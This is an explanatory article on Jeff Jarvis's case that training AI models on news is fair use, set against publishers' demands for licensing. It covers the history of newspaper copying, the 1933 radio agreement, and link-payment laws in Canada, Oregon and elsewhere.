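# Jeff Jarvis on AI Training, Copyright, Fair Use and News Publishers

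## Who Jeff Jarvis is and what the dispute over AI training is about

Jeff Jarvis is an American journalist and journalism professor who argues that AI companies may train their models on published writing without permission or payment. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting the next word across an enormous collection of documents, including news stories. Many newspaper and magazine publishers want payment for those stories, and some have sued. Jarvis worked for publishers for about thirty years before he began to teach, and he thinks those seeking payment misread both the law and their own interest.

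In the United States, the dispute is mainly about fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work and that judges apply case by case. Legislators could also change the law, so much of the argument has taken place at hearings and in government inquiries.

### Jarvis's career and interests

Jarvis started as a newspaper reporter and editor at Chicago Today, the Chicago Tribune and the San Francisco Examiner. He then became television critic of People magazine, where, as he told Plottner in *The Whistleblower*, he came up with the idea for Entertainment Weekly, which launched in 1990. He was later Sunday editor of the New York Daily News, a critic at TV Guide, and president of Advance.net, the online arm of Advance Publications, the family company that owns the magazine publisher Condé Nast.

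In 2005 Jarvis became the first professor at the City University of New York's (CUNY) new journalism school. He had only a bachelor's degree, and called himself "a fake academic" in a farewell post on his blog, BuzzMachine. At CUNY he directed a centre for entrepreneurial journalism and created a degree in what he calls engagement journalism, which starts from listening to a community. He announced his departure in 2023 and is now an emeritus professor. His author page at Columbia Journalism Review lists him as a visiting professor at Stony Brook University and a distinguished fellow at Montclair State University's Center for Cooperative Media.

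Jarvis's most relevant book to this dispute is *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023), a history that presents print as an age society entered in the fifteenth century and is now leaving. He draws on it whenever he argues about copyright, which he regards as an invention of the print trade. AI has since become a large part of his work. He cohosts two podcasts about AI, *Intelligent Machines* and *AI Inside*, and edits a Bloomsbury book series about AI and society, as he reported in *Announcing ‘Intelligence’*.

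His main statements on AI and news run from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 he sent the federal Copyright Office a comment for the inquiry it had opened that August with the notice *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). He testified before a Senate subcommittee on 10 January 2024. In April 2024 he wrote a paper on a California bill to make large platforms pay publishers for linking to news, and in April 2025 he testified on a similar bill in Oregon. In "APIs for news", a December 2025 essay for the journalism site Nieman Lab, he proposed a defined channel for AI systems to request news.

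Two of those five statements come from work that a business lobby commissioned. In *Oregon Senate Bill 686*, Jarvis (2025) disclosed that the California Chamber of Commerce had commissioned the California paper and that his Oregon paper was adapted from it. The commission is a reason to check the papers' footnotes, though it does not make the history they present false.

His ties to technology companies are looser. In the farewell post, Jarvis said that no technology company had paid him. He also thanked Google for supporting his centre at CUNY, and three people he called his "Facebook friends (literally)" for supporting one of its projects. He said he had helped raise about $53 million in total, including grants from the Knight, Ford and Carnegie foundations. His statement about payment predates the Chamber's commission. The two disclosures do not conflict, because the Chamber is not a technology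 company, but quoting only the earlier one gives an incomplete picture.

Jarvis also has interests on the other side. His books were in Books3, a collection of digital books that developers used to train language models, so he could earn money if they had to license training text. In his written *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024), he recalled being "delighted" to find his books there, because he writes to spread ideas as well as to earn money. Stackforce's *Jeff Jarvis*, a copy of his career profile, also lists him as a board member, since February 2026, of the nonprofit that owns the New Jersey Hills newspaper group.

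### The publishers' side

The organisation Jarvis criticises most often is the News/Media Alliance, the main American trade association of newspaper, magazine and digital news publishers. It represents companies that own news, not reporters. In *Statement of Danielle Coffey*, its president, Coffey (2024), put its membership at more than 2,200 publishers, from the largest companies to neighbourhood papers. The Alliance grew out of a merger between a newspaper association founded in 1887 and a magazine association founded in 1919. Jarvis points out that it began to admit digital publications only in 2016, and he regards it as the voice of the old industry.

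The News/Media Alliance wants permission and payment, but it does not oppose generative AI itself. In its answer to the Copyright Office's inquiry, the Alliance (2023) offered its members' help in building the technology. Coffey and Jarvis testified at the same Senate hearing. The other two witnesses listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) were the head of the National Association of Broadcasters and Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast. Jarvis, who afterwards described himself as "the odd man out", was the only one of the four who did not speak for a media company or a media trade group.

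In December 2023, two weeks before that hearing, the New York Times sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement. Aspen Digital's *Issue 1* (2026), a newsletter about AI and news, calls the case a proxy for a larger fight over whether AI companies must license journalism or may treat it as free raw material.

### How a news article enters a model

The process begins with a crawler, a program that collects web pages. It requests a story from the newspaper's server much as a reader's browser does, then saves the page. Some AI companies run their own crawlers. Developers can also use Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the web and shares the archive for free. Jarvis told the Senate that it had gathered 250 billion pages over sixteen years and that scholars had used them in 10,000 research papers.

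Engineers then turn the raw pages into a dataset by stripping out menus and advertisements, discarding spam and duplicates, and adding text from other sources, such as collections of books. The dataset now contains a plain-text copy of the story, along with many millions of other texts.

The next step is training, in which software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose the story contains the phrase "the town council voted" and the model, given "the town council", assigns "voted" a probability of 2 per cent. The software measures how far that falls short of 100 per cent and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that "voted" would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. The finished model contains the adjusted numbers and no file of articles,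 but it can sometimes reproduce a passage nearly word for word, especially one that appeared many times in the dataset.

Copyright law regulates copying, and the company copied the story when the crawler saved the page, when engineers built the dataset, and again when the training software loaded it. The company made these copies whether or not the model ever repeats a sentence of the story.

A publisher can use robots.txt, a small text file on its website, to ask crawlers to stay away. Two lines tell Google's search crawler to avoid the whole site, one naming the crawler and one marking every page as off limits. Jarvis calls this a simple way to opt out, and many publishers use it. A study he cites in *APIs for news* found that reputable news sites disallow 15.5 AI crawlers on average, compared with fewer than one for misinformation sites.

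The file has limits, however. Crawlers can ignore it because it is only a request, so Coffey asked Congress to make web scrapers obey such signals. The file also does nothing about copies a crawler has already made. According to Jarvis, the Times demanded that Common Crawl erase the whole history of the newspaper's content, which he found disturbing. A publisher that blocks a search engine's crawler also loses the visitors the search engine would have sent. Coffey told the Senate that her members get more than 70 per cent of their referred audience from two platforms.

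### Training, output and retrieval

People on both sides say that AI "uses" the news, but the word covers three separate events. To see the difference, suppose a small-town paper called the Millbrook Courier publishes an investigation showing that the town overpaid a paving contractor by $400,000.

During training, an AI company's model learns from a dataset that includes the story. Readers see nothing at this stage. The story changes the model's numbers very slightly, and most of what it contributes is general, such as how sentences about councils and contracts are usually worded. The legal question is whether the company was free to copy the story to train the model.

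*Output.* Some months later, a user asks the finished model how towns get cheated on road repairs, and it writes four paragraphs. These may not resemble the Courier's story at all, or they may mention the $400,000 in different words. Copyright generally permits that because it protects a reporter's sentences but not the facts. The paragraphs may also repeat the Courier's opening almost exactly, which could infringe copyright even if a court had approved the training. Likewise, harmless output does not make unlawful copying in training lawful.

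*Retrieval.* Another user asks this morning whether Millbrook's mayor has resigned over the affair. The model finished training last spring, so it did not learn the answer in training. The chatbot searches the web, fetches the Courier's latest report, gives the model the text and the question, and returns an answer based on the report, perhaps with a link. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The chatbot copies the report when the user asks the question, and the user, who wanted that very report, may now see no need to visit the Courier.

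When a search engine does the retrieval, market power is also an issue. Coffey argued that a publisher dependent on a dominant search engine has little choice about letting it reuse stories in AI answers. She asked for antitrust law to deal with the problem, which copyright law alone would not resolve.

Jarvis argues that training AI models is fair use. In his account of the hearing, *In the echo chamber*, he gave the example of a model learning how the words "White" and "House" relate, and called that fair and transformative. For a product that quotes paywalled articles in its output, he accepted that terms of use and how the company got the text are legitimate topics for discussion. He complained that the magazine executive at the hearing had blurred the distinction between training and output by demanding a licence for any use.

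Coffey's statement also does not separate the stages, moving from the copying of articles for training to chatbot answers that compete with those articles for readers. The publishers have a legal reason to connect the two, because courts consider market harm when deciding fair use, and a model does a newspaper little visible harm until it starts answering questions.

### Fair use and the kinds of licence

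American copyright law gives judges four factors to weigh:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** A transformative use, one that gives the copied material a new purpose or character, favours the copier; a commercial purpose weighs against it.
- **Nature of the work.** Factual writing, including most news, has weaker protection than fiction.
- **Amount taken.** Judges ask how much of the work the copier took and how important that part was.
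- **Effect on the market.** Harm to the work's sales or value counts against the copier, above all when people use the copier's product instead of the original.

No formula combines the fair use factors. The Copyright Office says that no set number of words is automatically allowed and that the result depends on all the circumstances. In his Oregon paper, Jarvis quotes the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who says fair use in America means "the right to hire a lawyer". Jarvis argues mainly that AI training has a transformative purpose, while the publishers argue mainly that it harms the market for their work, including through lost licence fees.

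Anyone who copies copyrighted work without a fair use defence normally needs a licence. In a voluntary licence, one publisher and one AI company agree on a price and terms, and either can refuse. Voluntary licensing suits a national newspaper with lawyers better than the Courier, which an AI company may never contact.

Collective licensing is meant to solve that problem. Many publishers authorise one body to license all their work, so that an AI company can make one agreement instead of thousands. Coffey supports the voluntary form, in which each publisher decides whether to join. But competitors who set prices together can break antitrust law. In 2017 the Alliance announced that it would ask Congress for an exemption so that its members could bargain jointly with online platforms over payment for links.

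Under a compulsory licence, the law permits the use in return for a set payment, and the owner cannot refuse. The United States has such a scheme for music. A streaming service can get a blanket licence to reproduce songs without asking each songwriter, and the Mechanical Licensing Collective distributes the royalties. The Copyright Office's inquiry raised the possibility of a similar scheme for training data. Jarvis told the Senate that the idea concerned him, and Coffey urged policymakers not to regulate licensing markets as a first resort. A compulsory scheme would take away publishers' right to refuse, and it would require payment for copying that Jarvis believes the law already allows for free.

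## Jarvis's argument that training on text is like reading it

Jarvis made this argument in his 2023 comment to the Copyright Office and again before the Senate in January 2024. He starts with how reporters work. They read a rival's story, learn from it, make some calls and write their own version. They seldom pay the rival and often do not name it. They treat sources and experts the same way, and Jarvis finds it ironic that newspaper publishers object when AI companies also learn from published text.

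Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Journalists read, learn from and reuse each other's work without a licence, and news could not function otherwise.
2. A company that trains a model on published text does something similar.
3. If the law made AI companies license everything they use, it would give them fewer rights than journalists have.
4. Training should therefore count as fair use.

Jarvis discusses journalists at length but says much less about why training resembles their work, and his conclusion depends on both. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education who rarely agrees with Jarvis, supported him on this point. Downes added that reporters also draw on libraries, public records and press releases, so they can hardly claim to own everything in a story.

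Jarvis also worries about precedent. In the comment, he called the machine "an agent for users" and warned that limits on it could become limits on everyone's fair use. Because judges decide fair use case by case, a ruling against a company that sells a chatbot would not by itself bind a reporter taking notes. Scholars who copy large archives to search them by computer have more reason to worry, because their copying is closer to training.

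Jarvis also argued, without relying on the comparison with reading, that if developers may train only on free pages, models will learn from propaganda and spam while good reporting stays behind paywalls. This concern is in tension with his statement in the same testimony that it is "irresponsible to use large language models where facts matter". Anyone who followed that advice would have less reason to care whether a model had learned from good reporting. But the concern still applies because many people do ask chatbots about facts.

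### What remains when reading is a metaphor

Jarvis asked the senators whether AI should have "the right to read, the right to learn" and the right to use what it knows. Critics objected that software has no rights. In *In the echo chamber*, he agreed that a program does not read, learn or hold rights, any more than a broadcast tower can listen or vote. He explained that he had spoken metaphorically because claiming a right to read for Google or Meta would have opened "a whole can of PR worms".

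The concession changes whose rights are at stake. The argument now compares AI companies with news companies, and that comparison helps Jarvis less than it first appears to. A reporter at another paper may repeat the $400,000 overpayment from the Millbrook Courier's story about the paving contractor in her own words. She needs no fair use defence, because nobody owns the fact and she has copied nothing that copyright protects. The AI company needs one because it has copied every sentence of the story. The other paper would also need one if it saved the Courier's whole archive on its own server. Requiring a licence for those copies would not, in itself, give AI companies fewer rights than journalists.

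A good reply to this, which Jarvis does not spell out, is that software has to copy a page to learn from it, while a person does not. A law that requires payment for every copy therefore charges for machine learning but not for human learning, even when both take only facts and habits of phrasing from the page. The real disagreement is over whether fair use should make up for this difference, and judges have split over how far the comparison with human learning holds.

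Jarvis limits his defence to training. His example, the link a model learns between "White" and "House", is an easy case because thousands of stories contain the phrase and no newspaper could claim it. The Courier's investigation is a harder case. The overpayment may appear in only one place, so a model that can describe it has learned something from a particular reporter's work. The publisher would complain that someone else is selling answers based on reporting it paid for.

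Jarvis's position is much narrower than "AI has a right to read". He leaves open how a company got the text and how far its product may quote paywalled work, so his position does not excuse a company that broke into a subscriber archive or a chatbot that reproduces the archive for its users.

### Who owned the news before AI

Jarvis uses history to argue that free copying built American journalism and that copyright in news came late. He relies mainly on Will Slauter's *Who Owns the News?* (2019), a history of attempts to turn news into property in Britain and the United States. Slauter's work supports most of Jarvis's dates but also describes limits on copying that Jarvis leaves out.

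The first copyright law was Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710. Jarvis told the Senate that Parliament passed it for booksellers and publishers, who wanted a market in creative work, and not to protect creators. He had been more careful in his comment to the Copyright Office, quoting the historian Peter Baldwin's view that booksellers invoked authors' rights to take those rights for themselves. In Journalism History's *Slauter podcast* (2020), Slauter described complaints about piracy from publishers, booksellers and authors. The statute also made authors the first owners of their work, for a limited time. Jarvis is right about the lobbying, but his account to the Senate says too little about authors.

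The Library of Congress (2018) gives a more flattering history on its copyright blog, in which the statute freed publishers from Crown privileges and America's founders saw copyright as crucial to a free press. The dates only partly fit this account, because press licensing had lapsed in England in 1695 and newspapers multiplied in the fifteen years before the statute. According to Slauter, news publishers at the time took little interest in the new law. They sold advertising around a bundle of news, much of which they copied from one another.

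The printer Jacob Tonson held the sole right to publish an account of the trial of Henry Sacheverell, a controversial preacher. In an early lawsuit, Tonson stopped another printer from copying large parts of his text word for word, but he could not stop others from publishing their own accounts. Jarvis can still cite the freedom to retell an event, and publishers can still cite the ban on copying the text.

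Jarvis is correct about the first American copyright statute. The 1790 Act, reprinted in *Copyright Enactments Prior to the 1909 Act*, protected maps, charts and books. He raised it to rebut the New York Times, which claims in its complaint against OpenAI that strong copyright has protected news gatherers since the nation's founding. That claim poorly describes the nineteenth century. In an 1828 case about reprinted market news, a judge reasoned that copyright existed for works that made a lasting contribution to learning.

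Slauter found in *Toward a History of Copyright for Periodical Writings* that some publishers nevertheless claimed copyright in single articles, and even in whole issues, before Congress changed the statute. People treated a serial novel differently from a news paragraph or a price list. In the 1880s two forerunners of the Associated Press (AP), the news agency that newspapers own jointly, lobbied unsuccessfully for a bill to create a special copyright in news. Small papers outside these organizations fought the bill because they feared a monopoly, and opponents asked in a petition how anyone could copyright a fact he had not invented.

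Slauter (2016) explains in *Copyright and Credit* that newspapers could obtain blanket copyrights over most of their contents from 1909. Jarvis gives the same year and adds that people were still debating whether the law should cover news articles. This history shows that American news once managed without copyright, but it doesn't exempt AI companies from current law, which protects an article from the moment someone writes it.

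### The free exchange of newspapers

The Post Office Act of 1792 is Jarvis's best historical example. It let printers mail their papers to one another for free, and editors filled their pages with stories from the papers they received. Jarvis notes that some papers employed a "scissors editor" to cut out stories for reprinting. Slauter also describes the exchange as a primary source of news for most papers, since few could afford reporters in other cities.

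According to Jarvis's comment, publishers were annoyed only by a missing credit. In Slauter's account, editors also cared who was copying, how soon, and whether the copier sold papers to the same readers. They welcomed copying by an editor in a distant city who named his source, because it spread the first paper's reputation, but considered a printer across town who lifted the same story a nuisance. A morning paper's editor might object to copying by an evening paper in the same city, while a daily's editor might not mind a weekly copying news the daily had already sold while it was fresh. Slauter (2012) reports in *Who Owns the News?* that by the 1840s many editors were complaining of plagiarism and policing each other's acknowledgements.

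Some uses of AI meet these conditions better than others. A model that learned English partly from last year's Courier resembles the distant weekly because it comes late and does not obviously take the Courier's readers, but it gives no credit. A chatbot that retrieves this morning's report to answer a Millbrook resident's question is more like the printer across town, even if it names the paper. The exchange was also mutual, since an editor who copied from forty papers sent out his own to be copied. An AI company usually has no newspaper to offer in return.

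### Newspapers against radio

Jarvis's other precedent is the Biltmore Agreement of 1933, under which the radio networks accepted strict limits on broadcast news. Money drove the dispute. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1950) reported that network radio's share of national advertising had grown from 5.3 per cent in 1930 to 11.3 per cent in 1932. Newspapers' share, about 45 per cent, had not fallen.

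Jarvis says publishers threatened to stop printing programme listings. *Radio Invades Journalism*, a contemporary report in The Nation (1935), supports him, saying that publishers threatened to print listings only as paid advertising. They also hinted at a congressional investigation into how the government allocated wavelengths, which alarmed broadcasters who had to renew their licences every six months.

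The broadcasters' bulletin NAB Reports printed the plan's ten points in December 1933. Stations would get enough short bulletins for two daily broadcasts of up to five minutes each, the first no earlier than 9.30 a.m. and the second no earlier than 9 p.m. They could not sell the broadcasts to sponsors, and they had to pay the cost of preparing them. CBS would close its news service, and NBC promised not to start one. These terms match Jarvis's account fairly well.

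Jarvis told the Senate that the agreement barred commentators from discussing an event until twelve hours afterwards, which he called a "hot news doctrine", but the agreement's ten points contain no such rule. They confined commentators to background and banned "spot news", meaning fresh reports of events. The twelve-hour limit may come from later practice. The hot news doctrine is older than the agreement and comes from the Supreme Court's 1918 ruling in International News Service v. Associated Press.

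In that case the AP wanted to stop a rival agency from taking its news. Copyright did not protect facts, so the AP asked for another kind of right. The court called news "quasi property". The public could use published news as they liked, but a competitor could not copy or even rewrite it while it still had commercial value. This is an awkward precedent for Jarvis, whose argument assumes that news organisations may freely reuse each other's facts. The AP's own manager, Melville Stone, soon admitted that the agency would have to stop rewriting other people's stories. Slauter says some state courts still recognise the doctrine, but he does not think it has been very effective against news aggregators.

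The radio agreement lasted about fourteen months. About five hundred independent stations were free to ignore it, and new agencies formed to supply them. Twenty-seven publishers who owned stations bought the largest new service, Transradio, while publicly supporting the agreement. Some stations took their news from the local papers. The AP sued one of them, KVOS in Bellingham, Washington, and Broadcasting records that a federal judge dismissed the suit in December 1934. An appeals court then sided with the AP, but in 1936 the Supreme Court ended the case on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether the station could use the news.

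Jarvis concludes that radio took in and repurposed newspaper reporting, and that the public benefited. Publishers failed to keep radio out of news, but much of what replaced the agreement was a market in which stations bought news. Transradio claimed more than two hundred stations as customers by June 1935, and two of the old agencies had begun selling their news for broadcast. A publisher could cite this episode as evidence that a new medium can pay for news and still flourish.

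### Credit, payment and Books3

Jarvis wants to rethink copyright as well as defend fair use. In 2012 he led discussions on intellectual property for the World Economic Forum, which led to his idea of "creditright", a right to be named, and sometimes paid, for contributing to a creative work or helping it find an audience. Someone who inspired a song, remixed it or brought it to listeners could be credited alongside its composer. He suggested that digital ledgers might record these contributions, but told the Copyright Office that he had not fully thought the scheme through.

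Creditright resembles the old newspaper exchange, in which editors let others copy their work in return for an acknowledgement. It would be fairly easy to apply to retrieval, since the chatbot has a record of the page it fetched and can name the Courier. Applying it to training is much harder, because the finished model has no record of which sources contributed to a sentence. Jarvis does not say how a ledger would divide the credit.

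He also doubts that property is the right metaphor for culture, because one person's use of a text leaves just as much for everyone else. Slauter makes the same observation about news, and adds that because reporting is expensive and copies cost almost nothing, publishers struggle to recover their costs if everyone can copy. Copyright is one attempt to deal with that problem. Credit helps only if it brings in readers or money.

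Jarvis's pleasure at finding his own books in Books3 is consistent with his argument. But the collection held nearly 200,000 books, which its compiler had taken from a pirate site. A reporter who learns from a rival's paper has usually bought it, borrowed it or opened it on the rival's website. Jarvis can forgive the copying of his own books, but not on behalf of other writers, some of whom live on royalties. His pleasure also doesn't settle how the developer got the text, a question he himself called open.

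### Where training differs from reading

The most obvious objection is that training requires full copies and reading does not. Jarvis did not address this in his comment or his testimony. His account of learning explains why a company makes the copies, and purpose does count in fair use, but the company is still copying the text.

Training also differs from reading in scale. At a page a minute, without sleep, a person would need about 475,000 years to read the 250 billion pages in Common Crawl. The law can leave reading alone partly because people read slowly and forget most of what they read, and a reporter who learns from the Courier produces only a few stories a week. A model can answer millions of people a day. Jarvis regards this capacity as a benefit. He has imagined citizens recording a hundred school-board meetings so that AI could transcribe them and count how many boards were discussing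 book bans. Scale also helps his argument because the more text a model learns from, the less it depends on any one story. That weakens the Courier's individual claim more than it weakens the combined claim of all newspapers.

The publishers also object that the reader here is a business. Roger Lynch of Condé Nast told the Senate hearing, as The Decoder reported, that fair use exists for purposes such as criticism, parody, scholarship and research. Jarvis's opening example implies an answer, which is that newspapers are businesses too and sell stories that began with someone else's reporting. That is a fair answer for the reuse of facts, but it works less well for the copying of whole articles, which newspapers do not generally do to each other without permission.

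The last objection is that models can repeat what they trained on. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), using books from Books3. They counted a passage as memorised if a model had a more than 50 per cent chance of continuing it word for word for 50 tokens. By that test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4 per cent for an earlier Meta model of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey.

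Jarvis would treat any repeated passage as a matter of output, where he accepts that rules may apply. But a model can produce the passage only because training left it recoverable from the model's numbers, so training and output are harder to separate for Harry Potter than for "White" and "House". The problem may be slight for most books. The researchers tested books, not newspapers, but if models retain text because it is repeated across the web, they are more likely to retain an agency report that hundreds of sites reprinted than anything in the Courier.

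## Jarvis against the publishers' trade groups on licensing and payment

At the January 2024 Senate hearing, Coffey said that news revenue had fallen 56 per cent since 2014, while traffic to the top 46 news sites had risen 43 per cent. She argued that people still wanted news, but that the platforms distributing it kept most of the advertising money and chatbots would now keep the readers too. The comparison is rough because the biggest sites can gain traffic while the rest of the industry loses it. Jarvis agrees that the industry is in trouble but disagrees with Coffey about who should pay.

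Roger Lynch of Condé Nast had run the music service Pandora and started the streaming service Sling TV. Both depended on licences, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. In his testimony, published in full as InPublishing's *Roger Lynch testifies*, he said AI companies had built their tools with "stolen goods", and he asked Congress to declare that commercial AI needs a licence for both training and output. He pointed to bodies such as ASCAP and BMI, which already license songs for many owners at once, to answer the objection that nobody could clear the rights to millions of articles.

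Lynch warned that many publishers could go out of business before the courts ruled (Tobitt, 2024, *While New York Times litigates over AI, many media companies will liquidate*). He also expected little from negotiation, writing in *Questions for the Record* (2024) that some AI companies had told Condé Nast they were entitled to its content for free. The senators were sympathetic. According to The Decoder, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, called payment "morally right" and "legally required".

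By June 2026 the New York Times had spent two and a half years and more than $20 million on its lawsuits against AI companies. In his speech *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, told news executives in Marseille that AI needs talent, computing power, energy and data, and that AI companies pay for the first three. He put private AI investment in the United States at nearly $350 billion in 2025 and estimated that less than 0.5 per cent went to the people whose work supplies the data. That is at most $1.75 billion, less than the Times alone spent on its journalism that year. Because most deals are secret, the estimate depends on the few whose size reporters have learned.

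The publishers also cite these deals as evidence that a licensing market can work. In *Questions for the Record*, Coffey called early reports of training licences encouraging and noted that many developers already had agreements with her members for other uses. OpenAI has since signed deals with News Corp, the Financial Times and others, and Meta has signed one with Reuters. Aspen Digital reported that Amazon and Microsoft plan marketplaces where AI companies would pay usage fees set by publishers.

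Sulzberger is less confident, saying that many smaller news organisations had received no offer and that most publishers expected no significant income from AI. The deals show that some AI companies will pay some publishers, but a company may be paying to avoid a lawsuit rather than for the value of the text.

### Jarvis's objections to licensing

Jarvis thinks the payments are mostly political. He told a German trade magazine that technology companies were "simply purchasing the silence of these publishers" in the courts and legislatures, as reported in The Decoder's *AI companies' media deals are "pure lobbying," argues journalism professor Jeff Jarvis*. The Times is a counterexample, since it has signed licensing deals and still sues AI companies. But Jarvis also complained that the deals leave out local and independent outlets, and Sulzberger agrees with him on that.

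Jarvis also told the Senate that extending copyright to AI would put new and small competitors at a disadvantage. He called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Google can afford to license millions of articles, but a university laboratory that gives its model away cannot. Jarvis wants developers to share models and data freely, as Common Crawl does with its archive.

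Lynch came close to the same argument when he dismissed opt-outs. In testimony reported by the Missoula Current, he said existing companies had already trained their models, so opting out would only "prevent a new competitor from training new models". A licence fee could have a similar effect if established companies could easily afford it. Lower rates for small developers, or an exemption for research, would address much of this objection without making training free for Google.

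Jarvis's third objection is about independence. He told the senators he was offended to see publishers lobby the officials their reporters cover for protection. His Oregon paper gives an example. In 2019 the News/Media Alliance claimed that Google made $4.7 billion a year from news, a figure it had extrapolated from a Google executive's remark a decade earlier. The Times, a member of the Alliance, reported the figure without questioning it just before a House hearing on a bill the Alliance supported.

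The example is good because it concerns a news story, where readers do not expect the publisher's own interests to appear. It does not show that publishers should never lobby, since technology companies lobby against them. Sulzberger urged his audience to press legislators to protect copyright and require AI companies to disclose what they use.

### The Norwegian alternative

Jarvis contrasts the American fight with a project in Norway. On the morning of the hearing, he called Sven Størmer Thaulow, the data and technology chief of Schibsted, a large Scandinavian media company. In 2023, Thaulow had asked Norwegian publishers to contribute their text for free to a Norwegian-language model. Jarvis (2024), in *Why can’t we be more like Norway?*, reported that the project had two phases. In the first, universities and publishers found in their tests that a model built for Norwegian beat an adapted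 English one. The project might then add books, and if these improved the model, publishers and the government would discuss compensation. The partners left the division of any profits to a second, commercial phase.

Jarvis calls this the sensible approach, and it shows that publishers may contribute to AI without an advance payment. But a national organisation made a blanket agreement for the publishers, and any company could opt out. This is close to a collective licence that is free during research. The American publishers complain that AI companies copied their work without asking and then sold products built with it. Norway had not reached the stage where the same dispute over money would arise.

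### Why Jarvis sees a sequel to link-payment laws

Jarvis sees AI licensing as the continuation of a campaign that publishers began with search engines. A 2013 German law gave publishers rights over the short extracts that search engines show beside links. Google responded by showing extracts only from publishers that gave free permission. The publisher Axel Springer refused, lost 8 per cent of its daily visits and soon gave in. Spain made payment compulsory, so Google closed Google News there. Researchers whom Jarvis cites found that daily visits to Spanish news sites then fell by 8.4 to 14.6 per cent, and that regional papers lost more than national ones.

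Australia followed with a bargaining law in 2021. Facebook removed news for six days before reaching an agreement with the government. Lynch praised the law for bringing in $140 million a year for journalism, while Jarvis says nobody outside the deals can check who received the money or how they spent it. Facebook has since let its agreements lapse.

Jarvis sees the same trade groups making a similar demand of AI companies. He argues that in each case they ask legislators to require payment for an ordinary use of the web, and that they count what the platform gains from news but not what the publisher gains from the platform.

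### Canada's news ban and the disputed traffic figures

Canada's Online News Act, or Bill C-18, became law in June 2023. It required Google and Meta to negotiate payments to publishers for news on their services, including links. Meta instead removed news from Facebook and Instagram, finishing by the end of August. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

Jeff Elgie, who runs Village Media, a profitable chain of local news sites, told Jarvis that little of this was new money. About a third goes to broadcasters, which leaves C$67 million for print and digital publishers. Google had already been paying publishers an estimated C$25 million under deals it would not renew, and Meta had been paying C$25 million to C$30 million. The net gain is therefore C$12 million to C$17 million. Supporters of the law had predicted total payments of up to C$375 million. Elgie said he would tell the companies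 to "keep your damn money and give us the Facebook traffic back".

Jarvis told the Senate in January 2024 that publishers had lost "up to a third" of their traffic. In his 2025 Oregon paper, he put the loss at "as much as half". He gave no source for either number. The paper also reports that the sites of the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, lost 23 per cent.

Other measurements differ, partly because they count different things. Parker, Ross and colleagues found in *Old News, New Reality* (2024) that Canadian outlets lost 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Engagement means activity such as likes, comments and shares, so an outlet that can no longer post will lose nearly all of it, whatever happens to its own website. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* (2024) makes this criticism and cites an estimate by the analytics firm Semrush that the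 CBC's traffic fell by 6.7 per cent.

The Audit's *The Online News Act Disaster That Wasn't* used estimates from another firm, Similarweb, and found that visits to six large outlets had risen by an average of 31.6 per cent. Visits to the CBC rose 62 per cent, and only the broadcaster CTV lost visits. Yet Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology-industry group, also used Similarweb and reported large losses across the top 100 outlets. Big outlets may have gained while smaller ones lost, but estimates for the CBC alone range from a 23 per cent fall to a 62 per cent rise, so the size of the loss cannot be determined from these figures.

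Facebook was also sending less traffic to news sites outside Canada. Coffey wrote that its referrals had fallen by half in a year, and Lynch mentioned losses of more than 80 per cent for some publishers, so some of the Canadian decline would probably have happened without the ban. Jarvis's figures may be right for small sites that relied on Facebook, but they are not reliable for Canadian publishing as a whole. He names two small sites that suspended work after the law.

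His claim that Meta lost little is better supported. Two analytics firms found no meaningful drop in the use of its services. Coffey objected that Canadians did go to Facebook for news, and that the ban endangered people during wildfires. An early Canadian study, *When journalism is turned off*, helps explain how both could be right. It found that users posted screenshots of stories, which attracted as much engagement as news links once had, so Meta kept the discussion of the news even though publishers no longer got the clicks.

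### California and Oregon

California's link-payment bill failed in 2024 after the governor agreed with Google on a grant programme. In *Tech Giants Win Again* (2025), a column published by the Local News Initiative, Brier Dudley, who campaigns for such laws, reported that California and Google later cut the grants deeply.

Oregon's Senate Bill 686 called for payments of at least $122 million a year. Fuentes, a reporter for The Oregonian, traced the figure to Haaris Mateen, a finance professor at the University of Houston, who calculated what Google and Meta would pay if they fairly compensated Oregon outlets. The final text, in the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Amendments to A-Engrossed Senate Bill 686* (2025), divided the total into $104 million from the larger platform and $18 million from the smaller. It cited a Columbia University study as its basis. The study, which Mateen co-wrote,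 estimated that the platforms owed news outlets nationwide about $12 billion to $14 billion a year.

Jarvis calls the figure "specious". He says the study attributed 35 per cent of Google's revenue to news, while Google says news accounts for 2 per cent of searches. His criticism of the method is reasonable, although the 2 per cent comes from Google, which would have to pay. He also wrote that each platform would owe $122 million, but that was the total for both.

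The bill failed in the state Senate by 15 votes to 14 in June 2025, Oregon's public broadcaster OPB (2025) reported. Technology companies opposed it, and so did the public-interest group Free Press, which had testified that the bill fell well short of its aim of supporting local news (Free Press, *Problem-Plagued Oregon Journalism Bill Fails to Pass the State Senate*, 2025).

### Whether the lesson applies to AI answers

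Jarvis's case against link-payment laws depends on links bringing readers. The Millbrook Courier can show an advertisement or sell a subscription to a reader who clicks through from a search, but not to one who gets the story from a chatbot and never visits. Lynch made this distinction at the hearing, calling a search extract a "teaser" and an AI answer a complete response.

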